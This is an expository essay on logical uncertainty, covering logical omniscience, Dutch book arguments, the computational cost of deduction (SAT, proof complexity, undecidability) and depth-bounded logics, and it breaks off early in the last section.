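# Reasoning about unproved mathematical statements when deduction is costly and time is short

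## What logic and probability assume about a reasoner

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person can know the rules of chess perfectly and still not know whether White wins from a given position, or know the axioms of arithmetic and not know whether some equation has a solution. For well over a century after Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the spacing of the prime numbers in 1859, mathematicians did not know whether it was true. They still held firm opinions about it, gathered evidence for it, and proved theorems that assumed it. Researchers who study logical uncertainty try to work out which such opinions are reasonable and how they should change as a person thinks for longer. Logic and probability theory are the obvious tools, but their standard forms describe a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows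 from what they know.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this state from empirical uncertainty with the example of an observer who knows which algorithm a computer runs but not what it will output. If the output depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, thinking will not help, and the observer has to look at the coin. If the computer works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the observer can settle the matter by thinking for longer. Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will survive a storm does not know the wind speed and has not solved the equations either. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, whose abstract appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, likewise described a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but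 not the program's output, and they held that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this sort.

### Consequence and explosion

In classical logic, the standard logic, every statement is either true or false. A statement is a consequence of some premises if it is true in every case in which all the premises are true. People establish consequences by proof. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier statements. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, leads from A and "if A then B" to B. Kurt Gödel proved that in first-order logic, the system in which mathematicians usually formalise their theories, a statement is a consequence of some premises exactly when a proof of it from those premises exists.

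The definition of logical consequence does not refer to time or effort. A theorem with a three-line proof and a theorem whose shortest proof would fill a library are consequences of the axioms in the same sense. Logicians consider this a virtue because what follows from Euclid's axioms should not depend on who is reading them.

A second feature of classical logic causes more trouble for reasoners with limited time, which is that a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose someone accepts both A and not-A. From A, they can infer "A or B", where B is any statement. But not-A rules out A, so B must be true. Logicians call this explosion. It would be harmless to someone who noticed every inconsistency at once, because they would never accept both premises. But a tax code or a scientist's set of opinions may well contain a contradiction that nobody has found, and if it does, it classically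 implies every statement and its negation.

### Why a coherent reasoner knows every digit of π

Probability theory might look like the natural home for uncertain beliefs about mathematics. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and the usual view is that a rational person's credences obey three axioms. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, gives them in roughly this form:

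1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every statement A.
2. If A is a necessary truth, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B exclude each other, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Credences that obey the axioms are coherent. The second axiom already creates much of the difficulty, and the rest follows from a short proof. Any statement B and its negation exclude each other, and "B or not-B" is a necessary truth, so P(B) + P(not-B) = 1. Since neither term is negative, no probability exceeds 1. If A implies B, then A and not-B exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) ≤ 1. Substituting 1 − P(B) for P(not-B) gives P(A) ≤ P(B). A coherent reasoner is therefore at least as confident of every consequence of a statement as of the statement itself.

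Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Anyone who is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of φ. Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out that if φ is true, then 1+1=2 implies it, so a perfectly coherent person must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to not-φ gives φ a credence of exactly 0. A coherent credence in φ must therefore be 0 or 1, and choosing the right one requires knowing the digit. Before doing the calculation, most people would give φ a credence of about one in ten, which is incoherent whatever the digit is.

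Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. On Smithies's account, it requires certainty about all logical truths, equal confidence in logically equivalent statements, and at least as much confidence in each consequence of a statement as in the statement itself. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of the digits of π, even if the digits belong to arithmetic and not to logic proper. Whether the idealisation also requires certainty about arithmetic directly depends on what counts as a "necessary truth" in the second axiom. Smithies notes that a purely logical reading looks arbitrarily narrow. David Chalmers has proposed a wider one that covers whatever ideal reasoning could establish conclusively without observation, including arithmetic.

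*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) offers a plausible explanation of why anyone adopted such a theory. Statisticians first applied it to problems such as judging the bias of a coin from twenty tosses. In these problems there are few hypotheses and the logical relations among them are obvious, so it is harmless to assume that the reasoner sees them all. The assumption starts to look strange with even slightly harder material. Pettigrew's example is a first-year student faced with Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is true whatever the truth values of p and q, and a four-row truth table is enough to check it. Yet a student who has only begun the table is surely not irrational to be less than certain, or to grow more confident with each completed row.

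The statistician I. J. Good had already seen the problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), using the proposition that the millionth digit of π is a 7. By Good's own theorems, its probability was 0 or 1. Since nobody had done the calculation, Good thought it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to put the probability at about 1/10, but admitted that the theory did not allow this. Good therefore weakened the axiom that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities, so that it applied only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. Finding a contradiction in someone's beliefs would then show that the beliefs are unreasonable *now*, not that they had always been unreasonable. Good also pointed out that people constantly need such judgements. Chess players and applied mathematicians assume a theorem when it is very likely true and checking would take too long,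 and people do the same when they stop computing a convergent sequence because its last three terms are close together.

L. J. Savage, who had done much to establish the theory of personal probability, returned to the example in 1967 and added the cost of computing. In a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes at the start of a reply, Savage imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. The theory would require this person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox. The question is awkward for a theory of rational choice because whether to keep thinking is itself a choice, which the theory treats as already made.

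Good's amendment avoids the absurd result. It lets a person assign different credences to equivalent statements until the equivalence is discovered, but it gives no guidance on what those credences should be in the meantime. Someone who puts 1/10 on the digit being a 7 and someone who puts 99/100 on it for no reason both satisfy the weakened axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same criticism of later proposals that wait for a proof before imposing the inequality P(A) ≤ P(B).

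### The argument from betting

The main obstacle to giving up the second axiom is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed between the wars. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable given a person's own credences but together guarantee a loss. Pettigrew connects credences with prices by the rule that someone with credence p in a statement should pay any amount below p times the stake for a bet on it. For example, someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain should pay any price under 7 dollars for a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains.

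Suppose that an envelope contains a whole number n, and consider two statements about it.

- A: n is a prime number greater than 3.
- B: n² − 1 is divisible by 24.

A implies B, though few people see this at a glance. For such a prime, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so their product is divisible by 8, and one of them is divisible by 3. Someone who has heard that the number is probably prime, and who thinks divisibility by 24 is unlikely, might have credence 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, and so 0.7 in not-B. This person will pay 5.90 dollars for a 10-dollar bet on A and 6.90 dollars for a 10-dollar bet on not-B, for a total of 12.80 dollars.

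| The number in the envelope | Bet on A pays | Bet on not-B pays | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A true, B true (such as 7) | 10 | 0 | −2.80 |
| A false, B true (such as 25) | 0 | 0 | −12.80 |
| A false, B false (such as 4) | 0 | 10 | −2.80 |

The person loses in every row. De Finetti proved more generally that if the rows are the logically possible cases, a set of credences is open to a Dutch book exactly when it violates the probability axioms.

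The table has no row for a number that makes A true and B false. In that row both bets would pay, and the person would be 7.20 dollars ahead. The row is missing because the case is logically impossible, but the person does not know that and sees it as a way to win. The proof that the credences are irrational therefore depends on a list of cases that the bettor could not have drawn up. Hacking later built a weaker theory by changing the list.

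Suppose φ is a true statement about a single digit of π. A person who gives φ credence 1/10 will pay $8.90 for a bet that pays $10 if φ is false. This single bet loses money in every logically possible case, so it is formally a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who offers it to make a profit must have computed the digit first, and losing money to a better-informed opponent is not usually a sign of irrationality.

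A newer argument, due to James Joyce, is based on accuracy instead of money. It holds that credences are defective if some other set of credences is certain to be closer to the truth. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, describes it as very popular. It has the same weakness as the earlier argument, because "certain" again means "in all logically possible cases". Pettigrew points out that both arguments require omniscience only if those are the cases that matter.

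### The same closure in the logic of knowledge

The problem appears just as strongly without numbers, in epistemic logic, the formal study of statements such as "Anna knows that it is raining". The field took its modern shape in Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, gives the central definition. It starts with a set of scenarios and specifies, for each one, which scenarios an agent cannot rule out there. The agent knows a statement if it is true in all the scenarios that the agent cannot rule out. Learning that it is raining means ruling out the scenarios in which it is dry.

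The definition is plausible for facts about the weather but not for mathematics, because every scenario obeys the laws of logic. If φ entails ψ, then ψ is true in every scenario where φ is true, so an agent who knows φ automatically knows ψ. Every agent also knows all statements that are true in every scenario, without any reasoning. On this model, a child who has learned what a prime number is knows whether any given number is prime, however many digits it has.

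Jago lists seven closure conditions of this kind, some of which look modest. One of them, closure under known implication, requires that whoever knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. This seems reasonable for a single step but is absurd for a billion steps, and the condition applies without limit. If an agent knows the axioms of a system whose only rule is modus ponens, it must also know the theorems that follow in one step, then those that follow in two, and so on for everything that has a proof.

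Hintikka was aware of this and at first defended the logic by reinterpreting it. He took the rules to describe which denials of knowledge are "indefensible", rather than what people know. If an argument that you would accept leads from what you know to q, it would be irrational to keep insisting that you do not know whether q is true. Roderick Chisholm and Max Hocutt found this defence circular, and Jago explains why. If "indefensible" depends on arguments that the person would actually accept, it does not match the logic, because some statements are too long for anyone to parse and some people reject classical rules on principle. If it depends only on whether a proof exists, it matches the logic but just restates the closure condition that needed defending. Jago's argument seems right. By 1975 Hintikka had changed his approach and allowed scenarios that look possible to a person but contain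 a hidden contradiction.

### What follows, and what to believe now

Gilbert Harman thought that the whole difficulty comes from confusing deductive logic with a theory of reasoning. Deductive logic is about relations between propositions, while a theory of reasoning is about which beliefs people should adopt, keep or drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* quotes Harman's remark that "logical principles are not directly rules of belief revision". Getting from logic to advice about belief requires a further principle, and the obvious candidate is that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply.

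Harman and others have raised several objections to the principle that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail, none of which casts doubt on classical logic itself. Suppose you believe p and believe that p implies q, and then notice that q is absurd. Modus ponens is still valid, but the sensible response may be to give up p, since logic rules out the combination of beliefs but doesn't determine which of them should go. Beliefs also have endless trivial consequences. "I am wearing blue socks" entails "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly", and it would be foolish to use scarce time and memory on such consequences. Other consequences are too hard to derive, as in the encyclopedia's example of an arithmetical statement of great interest whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people ought to do only what they can do, nobody ought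 to believe that statement on the basis of the axioms. Finally, a contradiction classically entails every statement, so a person with one undiscovered contradiction among their beliefs would have a duty to believe everything.

In the preface paradox, inconsistency seems reasonable. A careful author believes each claim in a long book, but also believes from experience that at least one of them is false. Credences handle this well. If the book makes 300 independent claims and the author is 99 per cent confident in each, the chance that all are true is only about 5 per cent, so the author can be confident in every claim and still nearly certain that the book contains an error. This is one good reason to include probabilities in a theory of reasoning, but the approach doesn't help with the digit of π, because the calculation assumes that the author knows how the claims relate to one another.

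John MacFarlane considered a restricted bridge principle, on which people ought to believe the consequences that they *know* to be consequences. This handles the unreachable theorem, but not clutter or the case in which one should give up p. It resembles Good's amendment to the probability axioms and has the same gap, since it gives no guidance until a proof is found. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, thinks that the debate has conflated different questions. Logic might supply directives for the person who is reasoning, or a standard by which an onlooker evaluates the result, and a good standard need not be a usable directive. For example, a chess engine's verdict is an excellent standard for judging a move, but a player without an engine cannot use the advice to play the engine's move.

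If Harman's distinction holds, a reasoner with limited time can accept classical logic as an account of what follows from what. The 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, but the reasoner still lacks a rule for what to believe about it before computing it, and neither logical consequence nor the probability axioms can provide one.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Many philosophers who accept all this still treat omniscience as a true description of perfect rationality, not as a convenient falsehood. Ecologists use a convenient falsehood when they treat the size of an animal population as a continuous quantity, although animals come in whole numbers, because the mathematics is easier and the error is small. Smithies considers the view that omniscience is a falsehood of this kind and rejects it, maintaining that ideal rationality really does require certainty about every logical truth.

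Richard Foley objected in 1993 that knowing all the empirical facts would be splendid too, yet nobody calls a person irrational for falling short of that. David Christensen answered with an example. Kelly is aware of a grizzly bear cub close by, and she also knows that being close to a cub is dangerous, but she fails to put the two together. Cherry also knows that cubs mean danger but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argued that removing every mistake of Kelly's kind leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience, whereas removing bad reasoning never leads to knowledge of where the cubs are. Smithies builds on this and attributes the difference to the source of justification: experience justifies empirical beliefs, while a logical truth by itself justifies belief in that truth, whether or not anyone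 has noticed it.

The bear cub example is convincing for one-step inferences from facts a person has in mind. Kelly's lapse is blameworthy largely because the inference was so easy. Whether the example extends to inferences of a trillion steps is disputed, and the argument depends heavily on the phrase "in the limit".

Isaac Levi defended the ideal by arguing that a person who fully believes some axioms is committed to all their consequences. On his view, someone who fails to recognise a consequence has not lived up to that commitment, and the remedy is training or better aids to calculation. The logician Haim Gaifman replied that limited deductive power is no more a defect of rationality than limited running speed is, and a coach who judged runners against infinite speed could not help them improve.

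A possible answer to this line of thought, from Smithies, is that rationality can demand what a person is unable to do. Patients with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, cannot shake off the belief, but it is still irrational. This comparison seems weaker than Gaifman's, because most people do not have Capgras delusion, while Smithies grants that no finite creature could grasp all the logical truths, which are infinite in number and have no upper limit on their complexity. Smithies therefore distinguishes ordinary standards of rationality, which allow for human limits, from ideal ones, which do not. Pettigrew reaches a similar division from the opposite side, holding that the logically ignorant can be perfectly rational and that omniscience remains a requirement for agents with no limits on computation or storage.

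Skipper disputes even that concession in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, arguing that logical omniscience can conflict with the duty to proportion belief to evidence. Trustworthy doctors might mistakenly tell a flawless logician that a drug is corrupting her proofs. Ignoring them would be dogmatic, but if she lowers her confidence in a theorem, she is no longer omniscient. Smithies would reply that such reports can stop a person from using their justification for a logical belief, but cannot take it away.

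Even if the defenders of the ideal are right, it gives poor guidance to anyone who falls short of it, and trying to get as close to it as possible is the wrong remedy. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who is almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9, and they remark that one would be suspicious of such a person's methods. If the digit happens to be a 9, this reasoner's credence is far closer to an omniscient reasoner's than that of a careful person who gives that digit a probability of one in ten. Explaining why the careful person reasons better therefore requires a standard that takes account of what each of them had time to work out.

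## How expensive deduction is

Deduction is easiest to check in propositional logic, which deals only with simple statements and the ways that "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" combine them. A truth table settles any question about what follows from what in this logic by listing every combination of true and false for the simple statements, one per row. A table for n independent statements has 2^n rows. Peirce's law, which involves two statements, needs only four rows, but 100 statements need 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each extra statement doubles the number of rows. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more statements in the same time.

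*Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, challenges a view associated with W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that we can interpret people only by treating their beliefs as consistent. Cherniak asked what keeping them consistent would require. He imagined a computer that checks one row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, a distance of about 10^-13 centimetres. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10^41 rows. The table for 138 independent statements has more than 3 × 10^41. Using today's estimate of 13.8 billion years lowers the limit by one statement. By comparison, Cherniak roughly estimated that a human mind holds about three million words, facts, memories and skills.

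The calculation shows only how much work one inefficient method takes. Most of a person's beliefs are unrelated to each other, and someone whose thousand beliefs fell into unrelated groups of ten could check them with 100 tables of 1,024 rows each. Showing that deduction itself takes a lot of computation requires an argument that covers every possible method.

### Whether a better method exists

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the length n of the input. It usually counts a computation as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so it meets this standard, but filling in a truth table does not.

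P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Sudoku is an example of an NP problem, because a completed grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. Another is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether a formula is true in at least one row of its truth table. That row is the certificate. Testing a set of beliefs for consistency is the same problem, since the beliefs are consistent if some row makes them all true.

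Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for SAT would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The proof describes the run of any certificate-checking program in one long formula, whose letters represent the contents of each memory cell at each moment. Some assignment of true and false to the letters makes the formula true exactly when some certificate makes the program answer "yes".

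A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when no row makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so checking a deduction is SAT with the "yes" and "no" answers reversed. With no premises, the conclusion follows exactly when it is a tautology, meaning that it is true in every row. A "no" answer then has a short certificate, which is any row where the formula is false. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard result that deciding tautologies is coNP-complete. Swapping the answers of a program that decides a problem adds almost no running time, so a polynomial-time test for tautologies exists if and only if P = NP.

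Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, largely because decades of effort have failed to produce a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem. The question was still open in early December 2026. The month before, first Anthropic and then OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), says that people had considered it a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix, a relative of the determinant. Computing the determinant takes only polynomially many additions and multiplications, but the permanent needs more. Anthropic's proof shows that it needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which is still far below the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method. The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) cites the Oxford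 researcher Varun Kanade's view that P versus NP will need new mathematical methods.

The claim that no efficient method exists for propositional deduction therefore depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule out a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps. That is more than polynomial, but for n = 100 it comes to about 2 × 10^13 steps, or between five and six hours at a billion steps a second. People who say that deduction takes *exponential* time in the worst case are assuming something stronger than P ≠ NP.

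### How long a proof has to be

Mathematicians look for proofs instead of filling in truth tables, and a proof can cover an astronomical number of rows in a few lines. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that some proof system gives every tautology a proof of polynomial length if and only if NP = coNP. A proof certifies that a formula is a tautology, so such a system would put the tautologies in NP, which would make NP equal coNP. Most researchers expect that NP ≠ coNP, in which case every proof system leaves some tautologies with only extremely long proofs. NP ≠ coNP is also unproved, and proving it would settle P ≠ NP.

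Some results about particular proof systems do not depend on any conjecture. The best known concerns resolution, the basis of many automated theorem provers. Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives such as "p or not-q or r". From "p or q" and "not-p or r" it derives "q or r". To prove a conclusion, one adds its negation to the premises and applies the rule until two clauses directly contradict each other.

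In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. The principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes, which even a child can see. Expressing it in propositional logic takes one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, or 10,100 variables for 100 holes.

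Two years later Sam Buss showed that ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic have polynomial-length proofs of the same principle. His proofs are shorter because their lines can be formulas that count the pigeons, which clauses cannot do compactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has proved that any family of tautologies is similarly hard for the textbook systems. A reasoner who is stuck may therefore need more expressive formulas more than extra time, and may be unable to tell which.

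A short proof can also be hard to find. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that if P ≠ NP, no program can find resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one.

### Why SAT solvers often succeed anyway

Engineers solve huge instances of SAT every day. Chip designers, for example, check circuits with programs called SAT solvers, and the formulas can have millions of letters. This seems hard to reconcile with the claim that SAT is so difficult.

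A modern solver picks a letter, gives it a value and works out which other values that forces. If p is true and one of the clauses is "not-p or q", then q must be true, which may force further values. When this leads to a contradiction, the solver finds which of its choices caused it, records a new clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. If three choices caused the contradiction in a formula with 100 letters, the new clause eliminates 2^97 rows of the truth table, an eighth of the total.

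The method works well when the values of a few letters settle nearly everything else. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called such a set of letters a backdoor. They found a backdoor of 12 letters in a logistics formula with nearly 7,000. Once those 12 have values, simple propagation settles the rest, so there are at most 4,096 cases to try. Formulas from circuits and schedules often have this structure because people design both in parts, with limited connections between them.

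Solvers still fail where the structure is missing or has the wrong form. Every clause that a solver of this basic kind records follows from earlier ones by resolution, so when it finds that a formula has no satisfying row, the record of its run amounts to a resolution proof. Haken's theorem therefore applies to it on any hardware. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, described the solvers of the time as trying one arrangement of pigeons after another without detecting why none could work. Special routines for counting or for exploiting symmetry make the pigeonhole formula easy, but each routine helps only with formulas that have the matching pattern. Randomly generated formulas have no known pattern to exploit. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that such formulas, if they have enough clauses, almost always lack satisfying rows and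 almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

Deduction can require a lot of computing resources even when it succeeds. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue leaves some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, in a single colour. Checking all 2^7825 colourings one by one was infeasible. The solver's proof took up about 200 terabytes.

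Lance Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity blog, June 2026) distinguished the formal conjecture from its practical meaning, and argued that AI and other advances were already bringing most of the benefits that people expected from P = NP. An NP-complete problem can still be solvable in many practical cases, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest formulas of each length, and practical formulas are seldom the hardest. NP-completeness alone therefore doesn't show that a particular question is out of reach. But a reasoner usually can't tell beforehand whether a formula has a small backdoor. A solver that has run for an hour may finish in the next minute or may run for longer than anyone can wait, and the reasoner needs some opinion in the meantime.

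### Beyond propositional logic

Mathematics also needs "every" and "some", which belong to first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936, without assuming any conjecture, that no program can decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is valid, meaning true under every interpretation.

The argument uses Turing's halting problem. Suppose that a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. One could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite. D would then halt on its own text exactly when it doesn't halt on it, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. For any program and input, one can write a first-order sentence that is valid exactly when the program halts on that input. A program that could test any first-order sentence for validity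 would therefore serve as H, so it cannot exist either.

A systematic search through all proofs will eventually find a proof of any valid sentence. If the sentence is not valid, the search may never end, and failing to find a proof, however long the search has run, doesn't show whether the sentence is valid. Standard theories of rationality assume a perfect logician who can always determine in finite time whether a sentence follows from given premises. Cherniak pointed out that such a logician would have to do what no algorithm can. He was surprised to find no earlier discussion of the point.

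A person with limited time may care only about proofs of manageable length. Kurt Gödel considered this restriction in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. One can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length. For n = 1,000 this means around 2^1000 strings, and Gödel asked whether a much faster method exists. If a machine needed only about n or n² steps, he wrote, it could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. One would choose n so large that a negative answer left no reason to think further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests 100 million symbols, or about 25,000 pages, as a length beyond human comprehension. In modern terms Gödel's problem is NP-complete, so even with a limit on proof length, the difficulty again depends on P ≠ NP.

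The limit also excludes some short theorems. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with n symbols that has no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any statement is a theorem of PA by searching all proofs up to that length, and no program can decide this.

Gödel's methods produce an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when G has no proof in PA of fewer than 10^100 symbols. If G had such a proof, it would be false, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Assuming that PA proves no falsehoods of this simple kind, G is true, so every proof of G in PA has at least 10^100 symbols. Such a proof exists, because G can be confirmed by checking every string of fewer than 10^100 symbols, and PA can carry out any finite check.

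The reasoning in the last paragraph nonetheless established G in a few lines, using an assumption about PA's reliability that PA cannot prove. If one adds the consistency of PA as a new axiom, G has a short formal proof. In 1936 Gödel announced a general result of this kind, that moving to a stronger system can shorten the proofs of some theorems that the weaker system already proves by more than any given computable function. Logicians call this speed-up. However, the shorter proof is only as trustworthy as the extra axiom.

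Contradictions can also require very long derivations. In 1971 Rohit Parikh added a notion of "feasible number" to arithmetic, with axioms that 0 is feasible, that adding 1 to a feasible number gives another, and that a certain gigantic number is not feasible. These axioms are inconsistent, because adding 1 to 0 enough times gives the gigantic number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for a suitable choice of that number, any derivation of the contradiction has at least 2^1000 lines. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the theory does too, but nobody will ever derive an explicit contradiction from its axioms.

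### Coherent credences cost as much

Using probabilities instead of proofs does not avoid this difficulty, because the probability axioms impose logical constraints, and checking them is itself a hard problem. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B". To check whether these credences are consistent, we try to distribute a total weight of 1 over the rows of the truth table so that the rows where each statement is true add up to its credence.

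| Row | Weight that the credences require |
| --- | --- |
| A and B both true | 0.2 |
| Only A true | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Only B true | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Both false | at least 0 |

The weights add up to at least 1.1, so the credences are incoherent. With n simple statements, there are 2^n weights to find. The problem of checking whether credences are coherent is called probabilistic satisfiability. It goes back in essence to George Boole, and George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved it NP-complete in 1988.

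Checking whether credences are coherent is at least as hard as SAT, because if every clause of a formula has a credence of 1, those credences are coherent exactly when some row of the truth table makes all the clauses true. The problem is in NP despite its 2^n unknown weights. The weights satisfy linear equations, so if m credences are coherent, some solution puts weight on at most m + 1 rows. Fifty coherent credences therefore have a certificate with at most 51 rows, although finding those rows may be very hard.

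Starting from a distribution that is coherent by construction does not avoid the work of deduction either. Suppose a reasoner treats 100 simple statements as independent tosses of a fair coin. The coherent credence in any formula built from them is then the proportion of truth-table rows in which the formula is true. This proportion is 1 exactly when the formula is a tautology and 0 exactly when it is a contradiction, so computing it exactly would also show whether the formula is either one.

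A rough answer takes little computation, though, because checking 10,000 random rows will usually give the proportion to within one percentage point. But sampling can't distinguish a tautology from a formula that is false in a single row out of 2^100, and the axioms require complete certainty about a tautology. Sampling also fails after the reasoner learns that a formula is true, if that formula is true in only a tiny fraction of rows, because a random sample will almost never include one of those rows. The problem is worse for the whole of arithmetic, where no program can compute coherent credences at all.

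### Knowledge as having a method

If deduction takes this much computation, perhaps an account of knowledge should mention it. Aaronson's 2011 essay makes the fullest case for this. One of its examples compares 2^43112609 − 1, the largest prime known that year, with the next prime after it. That description picks out exactly one number, and a program could certainly find it eventually, yet nobody would say that this second prime was known. Aaronson proposes that the difference is efficiency. There is a fast algorithm for writing out the digits of the first prime, but no algorithm that anyone could prove to be similarly fast for the second. A proof of Cramér's conjecture, which limits the gaps between primes, would change this, because a short search from the first prime would then be certain to find the second.

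The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives another example. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps by noticing that it is 40² − 3², but far fewer can find the prime factors of 1591. Both questions concern the same fact, so an account of knowledge as a list of facts has trouble explaining how someone can answer one and not the other. Aaronson argues that knowing the answer means knowing how to answer a family of similar questions in a reasonable time. A person can have a fast method for multiplication without having one for factoring.

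Alan Cobham's work of 1965 shows that rules for this kind of knowledge don't have to bring back omniscience, even if they let an agent that can compute two functions efficiently compute one and then apply the other to the result. Cobham started with a few simple operations, including addition and multiplication, and allowed people to combine them and to repeat them a limited number of times. The resulting functions are exactly those computable in polynomial time. An agent can therefore know how to do everything that follows from these rules and still be unable to play perfect chess on an n × n board, which provably takes more than polynomial time.

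One of Aaronson's three objections to this approach is that if an agent already "knows" every efficiently computable function, it is unclear how the agent could learn a new algorithm. The reply is that people may not recognise that an algorithm they have solves the problem in front of them. That failure still needs explaining, but the approach explains some ignorance, because certain problems may have no fast algorithm.

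What a person knows can also depend on whether they recognise that a question belongs to an easy family. Anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can tell at once that it is composite, while someone who sees only a large number may think the question is hard.

The most serious objection seems to be the one from single cases. Perfect play in chess on an 8 × 8 board takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so it treats any fixed number as efficient. Aaronson answers that such enormous constants are rare enough in practice for growth rates to remain a good guide, but he concedes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience. He thinks the theory describes a well-understood limiting case, in which questions grow without bound.

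A reasoner with a deadline usually faces one question, such as what the 87,653rd digit of π is. But MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that one has to evaluate a method of assigning credences over a whole set of questions, and weigh its accuracy against the computing resources it uses. A single yes-or-no question is not enough, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", answers it correctly and immediately.

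## Logics that limit how far a reasoner can deduce

Several logicians have defined kinds of consequence weaker than the classical one that cover only what a reasoner could work out with limited effort. Someone who reasons by such a logic may fail to believe some of what their premises classically imply, and the logic specifies which implications these are.

The most thoroughly developed proposal is a family of depth-bounded Boolean logics, which D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay set out in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* (2013). They take up the old puzzle of why finding out whether an argument is valid can take longer than the age of the universe if, as philosophers often say, the conclusion of a valid argument contains no information beyond what is in the premises. Their answer is that some inferences only use information the reasoner has, while others require the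 reasoner to suppose things they do not know.

### Inference without suppositions

A classical truth table makes every statement either true or false. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, point out that this leaves no room for an agent's temporary ignorance of which it is. Depth-bounded logics add a third option. A reasoner may have the information that a statement is true, the information that it is false, or neither, in which case the statement is undetermined. An undetermined statement is still true or false, as in the classical account, but the reasoner lacks the information to tell which.

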